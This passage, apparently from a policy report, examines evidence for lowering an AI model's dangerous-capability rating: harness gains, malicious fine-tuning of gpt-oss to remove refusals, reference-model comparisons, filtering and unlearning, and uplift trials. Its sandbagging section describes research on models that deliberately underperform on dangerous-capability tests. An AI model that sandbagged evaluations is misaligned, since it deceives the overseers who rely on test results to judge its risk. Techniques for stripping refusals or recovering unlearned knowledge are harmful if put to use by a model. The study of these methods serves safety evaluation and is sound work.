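Outsiders can also improve a model's performance after its release. Strands Agents, which publishes open-source software for running AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Strands harness and 30.16% without it. The two scores may come from different sets of games, which would make the size of the gain uncertain. But anyone with access to the model can download and use the software.

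Gaps this wide are probably unusual. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to learn over a long series of moves, so losing earlier reasoning is especially harmful. On World-Class Biology, a test of specialist knowledge, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% with or without OpenAI's Codex agent software. Weak agent software is more likely to explain a model's failure on a long cyberattack than on a biology question.

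### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for maximum capability

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the larger of its two versions as dangerous as it could, using a method Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, on the same system OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general scientific ability.

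The researchers then trained the model separately in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, they trained it to answer specialist questions, search the web, and find errors in laboratory protocols, the skill in which it had been furthest below human experts. In cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a browser. They left out AI self-improvement because they considered the model far from the High threshold and doubted that a little more training would change that.

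Both the biology and cybersecurity tests used o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, as a comparison. The biology tests also included three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The version of o3 in the biology tests did not refuse requests. The cybersecurity tests used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. It still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on hands-on knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other three biology tests. On four other tests run with SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek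 R1-0528 with browsing. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, usually by a small margin. Its clearest lead was on troubleshooting questions that were not available online and that experts had written from protocols they had used themselves.

Cybersecurity training raised gpt-oss's score on professional-level challenges only slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, and every version of the model stayed below o3. The researchers also built five simulated networks, and no model they tested, including o3, completed any of them without hints. They tried having gpt-oss imitate a stronger model's successful runs and using software to choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points.

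Elicitation seems to help most when it removes a specific obstacle. Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and improving browser use. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. The cybersecurity failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

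Better software can sometimes compensate for such weaknesses, as it did for memory in ARC-AGI-3. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their own software was basic and that other researchers had improved results with systems that track progress and delegate parts of a task. The flat cybersecurity results therefore don't show that gpt-oss had reached its limit. Its failure on every simulated network is more reassuring, because it suggests a modest improvement would not have been enough.

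OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capability open-weight models already offered, without significantly advancing it. OpenAI then published the weights.

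The researchers acknowledge several limits to the study. The training sets were small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They did not test whether more pretraining, the early stage in which a model gains most of its knowledge, would restore material that OpenAI had filtered out. Most biology tests used harmless substitutes for the steps an attacker would need, and some measurements were noisy enough to hide differences of several points.

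METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent (METR, 2025). It asked for training data closer to the protocol-debugging test, and OpenAI added the exercises in finding errors in response. METR also asked for further checks on the test itself, and OpenAI reran all the models after correcting an early version that had overestimated performance. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight.

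The review was limited in scope. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve the published review. METR says that it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but that its conclusions did not change. The assumptions about the attacker also left out one plausible route to harm. A biology company could spend heavily on retraining gpt-oss for legitimate work and publish the result, which someone with a much smaller budget could then misuse.

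METR's main unresolved complaint was that OpenAI had published no clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it used a holistic process and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them with METR. Without those thresholds, an outsider could see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests but could not tell how far either model was from the High level.

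### Rating a model by comparison

Much of the case for gpt-oss was that it was weaker than a model already rated below High. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of comparison common, especially for models well behind the most advanced ones. It takes little effort because a developer can often use standard tests instead of an elaborate trial. The Forum also accepts a comparison with a model that particular safeguards have made safe, provided the new model will have the same safeguards. That comparison may justify a release, but not a lower capability classification.

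Any mistake in the reference model's rating carries over to the comparison, and o3 was a problematic reference. METR notes that o3 had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but the one on protocols. GPT-6 Astra later showed a very similar pattern, and OpenAI treated it as High. The two models may not have taken identical sets of tests, and OpenAI also considers other evidence. Still, being slightly weaker than o3 provides little assurance if o3 was itself close to the High threshold, as OpenAI's reasoning about ChatGPT agent implied.

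OpenAI has since become more open about its test thresholds. Two of the figures it gave for Astra, 54% for repairing protocols and 80% for hands-on knowledge, match the expert baselines in the gpt-oss study. OpenAI still uses judgement to decide how many of these thresholds a model must pass to be classified as High.

Testing one model more thoroughly than another can also distort the comparison. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open-weight competitors, so they probably underestimated the competitors. That made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer mistake before a release. A developer seeking a downgrade could easily make the opposite mistake by testing the candidate lightly and comparing it with a reference model that someone had tested thoroughly. Reusing the reference model's old scores is also a problem, because newer methods might lift that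 model over the threshold too. Testers need to use the same current methods on both models, and the reference has to remain below the threshold under those methods.

Even a fair average score can hide an important skill. The Forum says that a model with a qualitatively new ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate assessment even if it scores lower on ordinary tests. It also warns that an attacker could combine two models, using one for the steps the other fails at. Neither model would look dangerous if models were only compared individually.

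Small differences can also accumulate across releases. If a developer accepts each new model that scores no more than three points above the last one, five releases could add 15 points without any single increase causing concern. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach High or Critical in this way, and they recommend considering a model's absolute capability as well as how it compares with other models. For a downgrade, that means checking the candidate directly against the written threshold, because a comparison with another model is only indirect evidence.

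### How SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on 2 December 2026, is a good example of current outside testing. OpenAI provided several variants of the same model. One was railfree, one had only the biological filters around the model switched off, and others had the full safeguards planned for the public version. This let SecureBio measure capability and safeguards separately. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

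GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and about 39 points above the expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored almost the same on a newer version of the test that makes shortcuts harder. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, it did modestly better on a test about human pathogens and worse on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. When reproducing biological AI tools from scientific papers, its railfree variant achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of a reference score, depending on the tool. The railfree variant scored 69.8% on the task about DNA-synthesis checks, slightly below the 72.8% of the railfree GPT-6 Astra.

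The tests on which the model did worse than its predecessor are weak evidence for lowering its biological rating. The known difference on the DNA task is only three points, the predecessor was also rated High, and other scores rose. SecureBio concluded that the model remained highly capable, with mixed changes and no distinct improvement.

Refusal rates varied far more between variants than capability did. With the outer filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests on the DNA task, whereas comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The four variants scored between about 59% and 62% on the virology test. A rating that depended on refusals could have changed from one extreme to the other within two weeks, although the underlying model was the same.

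SecureBio's scores on the knowledge tests exclude questions that the model refused, whereas OpenAI had counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct. Excluding refusals represents the answers the model gave more fairly, but the scores could mislead if the model mainly refused the questions it would have answered best, or worst. Results from the railfree variant avoid most of this problem.

The shortage of time is harder to fix. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Earlier in the year, it had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week. These periods are long enough to run established tests, but they leave little time to develop new software for a new model, and outsiders can keep experimenting for months after release. SecureBio has promised to say publicly when it considers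 its access insufficient, which would help anyone deciding how much weight to give a low score.

### When the model holds back

Better tools and longer runs help a model that is trying to succeed. A model that sandbags scores below its ability on a test, and its low score looks the same as a lack of ability. OpenAI includes sandbagging among the capabilities it is researching, and defines it to cover both the ability and the tendency to sandbag. Mahran's proof rules out detecting a perfect imitation of a weaker model from behaviour alone, so the practical questions are whether testers can recognise a model that sandbags and whether training can recover the abilities it hides.

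In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) used prompts to make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their scores on general tests. This showed that the models could sandbag when told to, but not that they tend to do so unprompted.

Training a model has recovered hidden abilities more reliably than questioning it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that performed poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations often restored full performance without the password, and it could also restore abilities that the demonstrations did not cover. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers had no demonstrations but could score the model's answers.

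In a later experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the testers' task more realistic by setting two teams against each other. One team prepared models, some of which were sandbagging, and the other tried to identify the sandbagging models but could not do so reliably. Prompting did not reliably restore the hidden performance, but training did, even with a single correct demonstration of the task. Training sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so an increase did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

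That ambiguity matters for judging a model's honesty, but much less for classifying its capability. If a small amount of training raises a model's score above the threshold, the ability was easy to obtain, whatever the reason for the earlier score. These findings also give testers a reason to fine-tune closed models, because a model that sandbags might use its hidden ability in ordinary operation even if no outsider can ever train it.

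Hidden abilities may be harder to recover in practice than in these experiments, where researchers created them and knew what a good answer looked like. A model that learned to hide an ability during ordinary training might be harder to retrain, and for the most dangerous tasks, testers may have no correct demonstrations to train it on. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding successes, so it can't recover an ability if the model never succeeds during training.

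When testers suspect sandbagging and can't overcome it, OpenAI's framework suggests using a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored if it had tried. That estimate would also have to fall below the threshold to support a downgrade.

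## Evidence that a capability was kept out of a model or removed

A low score is more convincing when the developer can also explain why the model should lack the ability. One explanation is that the developer filtered the relevant material out of the pretraining data, so the model never saw it. Another is that the developer trained the knowledge out of the model afterwards, which researchers call unlearning.

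A model may hide an ability from every behavioural test, so an explanation of why it never acquired the underlying knowledge adds evidence that further testing cannot. In the earlier worked example, good filtering would lower the prior. If the prior fell from 30% to 10%, a negative result from the same test would leave a probability of about 2% instead of 8%. The 10% is only an illustration, and a developer would need evidence that the filtering had worked.

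### How filtering and unlearning work

To filter training data, a developer uses software to flag documents on a dangerous subject, discards them, and trains a new model on the rest. Filtering therefore can't lower an existing model's rating, though the new model might deserve a lower one.

Unlearning changes a model that has already been trained. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to make more errors on the unwanted material while training it normally on material the developer wants to keep. It minimises −L(forget) + α·L(retain), where L is the model's error and α sets how strongly to protect the retained material. Representation misdirection, or RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity on harmful prompts and preserves it on others. The third method trains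 the model on wrong answers.

Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of removal, under which the mutual information between the final weights and the answer is zero, so the answer cannot be inferred from the weights. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning had removed that fact, the final weights would not differ in any predictable way from those produced if the organization had dated from 1949 and the training text had given that year. A model that never saw the date, or anything that implied it, meets this definition from the start, whereas the developer of an unlearned model has to show that weights that once depended on the answer no longer do.

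### What filtering has achieved

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used another model to list key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A strict filter discarded any training document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. A milder version sent flagged documents in the final phase to a small classifier, which kept about half of them.

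O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about biological threats, and scored near chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They found no loss of unrelated ability. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those later safeguards, but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

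However, the researchers trained these models only until the unfiltered version passed 50% on a public multiple-choice test, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They used corrected versions of the test for their comparisons, but the models were too weak for the experiment to show what filtering would do to a model close to a dangerous threshold.

Anthropic reported more modest results in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), after removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin above chance. It caused no significant loss on the tests of harmless skills. The team left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

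In one of their experiments, adding a second classifier produced a filter that slightly raised the harmful score, even though that classifier had performed best on labelled examples. The examples were synthetic and may not have resembled real training documents. A classifier's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a filter works, and a developer needs to measure the filter's effect on the trained model.

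Experiments in 2026 suggest that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which can be learned from any text, while larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge. They have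 not confirmed the trend at the scale of the most advanced models, which are the ones that receive high ratings.

The benefit of filtering also depends on finding the dangerous material. When Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, the filtered model did as well on the subjects it was meant to exclude as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training.

### How unlearned knowledge returns

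Deeb and Roger devised a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. They made Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that gave almost no help in guessing one another, so the retraining could hardly have taught the model the remaining answers. For knowledge from pretraining, all three unlearning methods left a model that, once retrained, recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. Most of the facts had therefore remained in the weights after unlearning.

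Later papers also report that removed knowledge can be recovered. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports at least one successful attack against every removal method tested, and fine-tuning was especially effective. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports full recovery after fine-tuning on a small number of relevant examples, and some attacks aimed at biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that enough retraining restored the knowledge whichever removal method was used, although some methods took longer to undo than others.

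Some unlearned models resist retraining only because unlearning has badly damaged their general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on a modest budget. The model treated with the unlearning method RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Others regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed. A developer that reports resistance to retraining therefore has to show that the model still works on other subjects.

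*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) offers the best evidence that unlearning can withstand retraining. When its model was retrained on two of five forgotten topics, it correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000. Much less forgotten knowledge returned than in a similar test by Deeb and Roger. But 60 questions on three topics cover far less than a whole field such as virology, and the retraining was a tenth as long as the attack O'Brien and colleagues used.

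### Measuring the effort needed to restore a capability

Retraining can eventually teach a model almost anything, so a developer has to report how much retraining the capability takes. That amount means little unless it is compared with the amount needed by a model that never had the knowledge, such as one trained on filtered data. Rathi and Radford retrained their 1.8-billion-parameter models until each matched the unfiltered model on medical text. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the one treated with RMU, an unlearning method. The model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many, so by this measure the simpler kind of filtering was barely harder to undo than unlearning.

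Even the more durable results look cheap to reverse. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one run of the longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $50 in computing. They treat that attack as the most that would be needed to recover the capability, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resisting it.

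Maiwald and colleagues also trained ESM-2 protein sequence models on data without viral proteins. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, studied Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. The table gives the time each retraining took on an H100, a widely used AI processor.

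| Filtered model | Retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.72 hours | Predicted sequences from a virus species left out of the retraining about as well as harmless DNA |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 28.9 hours | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an unfiltered model |
| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | 12–20 hours, or $47–79 | Matched the unfiltered model in predicting viral protein sequences |

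None of these results measures the ability to cause harm. The first was also an easy case, because the retraining used close relatives of the missing species. When Wei and colleagues left out a whole genus, the next larger biological group, retraining helped much less.

It is unclear how the effort needed to restore a capability will change as models grow. Larger versions of ESM-2 took more effort to restore. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share.

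An attacker's main expense may be data rather than computing. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can easily run thousands more, but may struggle to find good data. They note that the datasets and tests behind their threat questions cost more than $200,000 to make. The difficulty of finding data varies by subject. Most of the relevant protein data is already public, and text that a developer filtered out of a web archive may still be on the web.

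### Public weights and models behind an interface

Once one person restores a capability to an open-weight model, they can share the result with people who could never have done the retraining. So even if a threshold concerns beginners, the developer should estimate how much effort restoration would take the most skilled person likely to publish a restored version. If retraining costs under $100, filtering alone would rarely justify a lower rating unless the missing data was very hard to get, and unlearning would justify one even less often.

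Filtering training data is more valuable if the weights stay private and outsiders can only send prompts, because no prompt can draw out facts the model never learned. Facts targeted by unlearning may still be in the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* used fine-tuning partly to find out how models might respond to prompts that nobody has thought of yet, so tests of whether fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge matter even for a model that outsiders can't retrain. Unless the developer shows that the knowledge is gone, unlearning should count only as a safeguard, like refusal training.

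Roland and colleagues propose a compromise in which a model learns each sensitive subject mainly in a separate module that the developer can switch off. In their tests, the method removed capabilities about as well as filtering and needed one training run instead of five. Switching a module back on restores the capability, so the full model would keep its high rating. A copy without the module could receive a lower rating if it passed the same retraining tests as a filtered model.

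### Looking up the missing knowledge, or working it out

A user can prompt a filtered model with the text that was left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with providing the text in the prompt.

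The researchers also point out that someone who can find the text could read it without a model. They designed their questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. The experiment therefore shows that a filtered model can answer questions about text it is given, but not that it helps anyone more than the text itself would. A stronger model might give real help by combining dozens of papers, noticing where they conflict and diagnosing a failed procedure. To find out, testers would need an uplift trial in which one group has a good library and the filtered model with a search tool, and the other has only the library.

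A model may also learn what its developer left out from the data that remains. Wei and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity, without fine-tuning Evo 2. The fitted model predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, so Evo 2 had learned useful information from the sequences its developers included.

Filtering training data is most convincing as evidence that a model lacks a capability when the capability depends on specific facts that the model can't deduce from anything else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. It is particularly hard to use for cybersecurity because attacking software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it. GPT-6 Astra exploited flaws that nobody had yet discovered,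 so its training data can't have contained descriptions of them. A filter strong enough to prevent that would probably make the model worse at programming.

### What a developer would have to show

A developer seeking a lower rating on this ground would first have to disclose what it removed from the training data, how it found the material and how much it probably missed. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering in 2025, but none had given precise details of how they filtered, how much they removed or how they judged success. The developer would also need to compare the model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, since a low score could have some other cause. Training a second flagship model would be extremely expensive. Pairs of smaller models are a reasonable substitute if the effect follows a steady trend across several sizes, although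 the flagship still has to score below the threshold.

The developer should then try to restore the capability, and continue until it succeeds or has used more resources than a realistic attacker would. It should publish how much data, computing and expertise this took. A single failed attempt is not enough. Deeb and Roger searched more widely for good training settings and broke a method designed to resist fine-tuning.

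Finally, the model must stay below the threshold when testers give it the missing documents and a search tool, both before and after retraining. If it crosses the threshold with documents that the relevant attackers could obtain, the developer has shown that the model lacks some knowledge, but not that it lacks the dangerous capability.

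## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

OpenAI's High threshold in biology and Anthropic's equivalent both concern how much a model helps people with only basic technical training. A benchmark measures what the model can do by itself, so someone still has to guess how much it would help these people. An uplift trial measures that help directly by comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't.

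### How an uplift trial works

Participants should resemble the people the threshold describes. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background, so a trial with experienced virologists, or with people who never studied science, would test a different claim. Researchers assign participants to groups at random because people who chose their own group might differ in ways that affect the result. For instance, keen AI users might choose the group with the model and also be better at looking things up.

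The comparison group determines what the trial measures. If its members have the internet but no AI, the difference between the groups' results shows how much the model adds to older tools. This is close to OpenAI's threshold, which is defined relative to the tools available in 2021. If the comparison group uses another company's model instead, the trial shows only which model helps more.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a harmless substitute task. In some trials, participants do laboratory work that requires similar skills but uses safe materials. In others, they write a plan, which experts grade and nobody carries out. The graders should not know which group a participant was in, and the trial should use a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

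A trial's outcome might be the share of people who finish the task, the time they take or an expert's score for their work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word doesn't specify the study design, the quantity measured or the direction of the effect. A claim of "no uplift" therefore means little until the reader knows who took part, what they did and what the comparison group had.

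Trials have become more important as benchmarks have become less informative. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that many benchmarks are close to saturation and that trials with people can set harder tasks that are closer to the real risk.

### From written plans to laboratory work

In early 2024, OpenAI published a study of GPT-4 involving 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. People with GPT-4 and the internet gave more accurate answers than people with only the internet, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so either could easily have been due to chance.

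Anthropic ran a planning trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the comparison group.

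Even this did not settle the model's classification. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) allowed for a return to lighter protections if further work showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. The threshold covers making and using a weapon as well as planning one. Anthropic also expected most of the danger to come from repeated help over long periods, which a two-day exercise can't reproduce.

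*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the largest trial, which tested laboratory work and comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 randomly chosen participants could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

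Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio between these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models having cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6.

Other measures tended to favour the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks combined, they estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

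*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends taking several well-defined measurements along a procedure and observing how people use the model, instead of relying on a single yes-or-no test. Volunteers in the pilot lost time because the AI invented details about the laboratory's equipment, which a completion rate alone would not have revealed. A developer seeking a downgrade still has to name one main outcome before the trial, because otherwise it could pick whichever of 22 steps gave the most reassuring result.

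### Trials of stronger models in 2026

Most 2026 trials of stronger models have again used small groups and written plans. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although graders judged none of the plans fully viable. To test its successor, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had seven chemists work with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports a significant benefit, but one unusually good or bad chemist in the three-person comparison group could change the result. The company found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passed its threshold for known weapons, and treated the model as though it did.

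A later exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 did not involve weapons. According to Anthropic, five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' work from the general microbiologists'. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Every team had the model, so the participants' opinions are the only evidence of how much it helped.

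Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. That is sensible if the model's rating is going to stay the same, but a developer that wanted to lower the rating would need to run the trial.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how a developer can read too much into a small trial. Reflection rated the biological risk of Beam, an open-weight model, as "Limited", partly on the basis of a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education beyond school. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

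Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, though it acknowledged that the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. The trial could not show this, because no participants worked without a model. Only one of the ten scores was nonzero, but this doesn't rule out much, since the 95% interval for the true share runs up to about 45%. The trial adds little support for Beam's rating, which compares Beam with other open-weight models and also relies on benchmarks.

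An ordinary significance test assumes that the model makes no difference and rejects that assumption only if the results would be surprising under it. As in the trial of bleeding treatments, a small sample makes rejection unlikely even if the effect is large. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If developers could lower a rating whenever a trial found no significant benefit, the cheapest and weakest trials would be the most likely to justify a lower rating.

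An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the trial, someone fixes a margin, Δ, which is the largest amount of help that would be tolerable. The test starts from the assumption that the model gives at least that much help, and the developer has to produce evidence against it. If n people in each group attempt a task, and shares p₁ and p₀ succeed with and without the model, an approximate 95% interval for the model's effect is:

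p₁ − p₀ ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) ÷ n]

The model passes only if the whole interval lies below Δ. A full equivalence test would also check that the model doesn't make people much worse at the task, but that is irrelevant here. Statisticians usually call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test.

Suppose a panel would tolerate an increase of up to 10 percentage points in the success rate on a stand-in task. The table shows three hypothetical trials. In each, 12% of people succeed with the model and 10% without it.

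| People in each group | Increase, with 95% interval (percentage points) | Statistically significant? | Whole interval below 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 (−6.7 to 10.7) | No | No |
| 400 | 2.0 (−2.3 to 6.3) | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 2.0 (0.1 to 3.9) | Yes | Yes |

The trials with 100 and 400 people per group both find no significant benefit, but only the one with 400 supports a downgrade. The trial with 2,000 per group finds a significant benefit and still supports a downgrade, because the benefit is smaller than the panel's limit.

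Narrow margins require very large trials. If the model adds nothing and 10% of people succeed with or without it, a trial needs about 190 people per group for a 90% chance of passing a 10-point margin. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples that number to about 760. Active Site's 153-person trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). But most of the cost was fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap.

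### Choosing the margin

Statistics can't determine how much help is tolerable, but one approach is to estimate how a given amount of help in a trial would change the risk of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold increase in success. A panel that considered a doubling unacceptable would have to set its margin below five, and probably well below, since this is only a forecast.

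Hong and colleagues were testing whether models improve performance, so they set no equivalence margin. Their interval for completing the core tasks extends to 2.62 times the internet-only rate, which would pass a fivefold margin but fail a twofold one. In absolute terms, the published counts imply an interval of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points, which would pass the 10-point margin in the invented example. A developer who chose the margin after seeing these results could therefore get either a pass or a fail.

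Absolute margins are particularly easy to pass when the task is too hard. If nobody in either group of 100 succeeded, then by the rule of three, the upper bound on each group's success rate would be about 3%, and the trial would easily pass a 10-point margin. The ratio of the two observed rates would be undefined. Researchers would learn almost nothing about the model, because even excellent advice might not have been enough in the time allowed. They can check for this with a positive control, such as a group helped by a human expert, much as drug trials may include a drug already known to work.

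### What a trial can miss

Careless work usually makes an effect harder to detect, so it makes an equivalence trial easier to pass. Participants may drop out, ignore the model or, in the comparison group, secretly use AI, which blurs the difference between the groups and brings the result closer to zero. Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit in growing cells when they counted everyone, but among the 128 people who attended regularly they found a significant one, with success rates of 79.7% with the model and 62.5% without it. A developer seeking a downgrade should have to show equivalence in both analyses.

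Participants may also use the model badly. Models can diagnose some problems from photographs, but 40% of the AI group in Active Site's trial never uploaded an image, even though everyone in the trial had four hours of training in AI. A determined attacker could practise for months. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear how much extra practice would have helped. Testers could find out by training one group far more thoroughly or pairing each participant with an experienced user.

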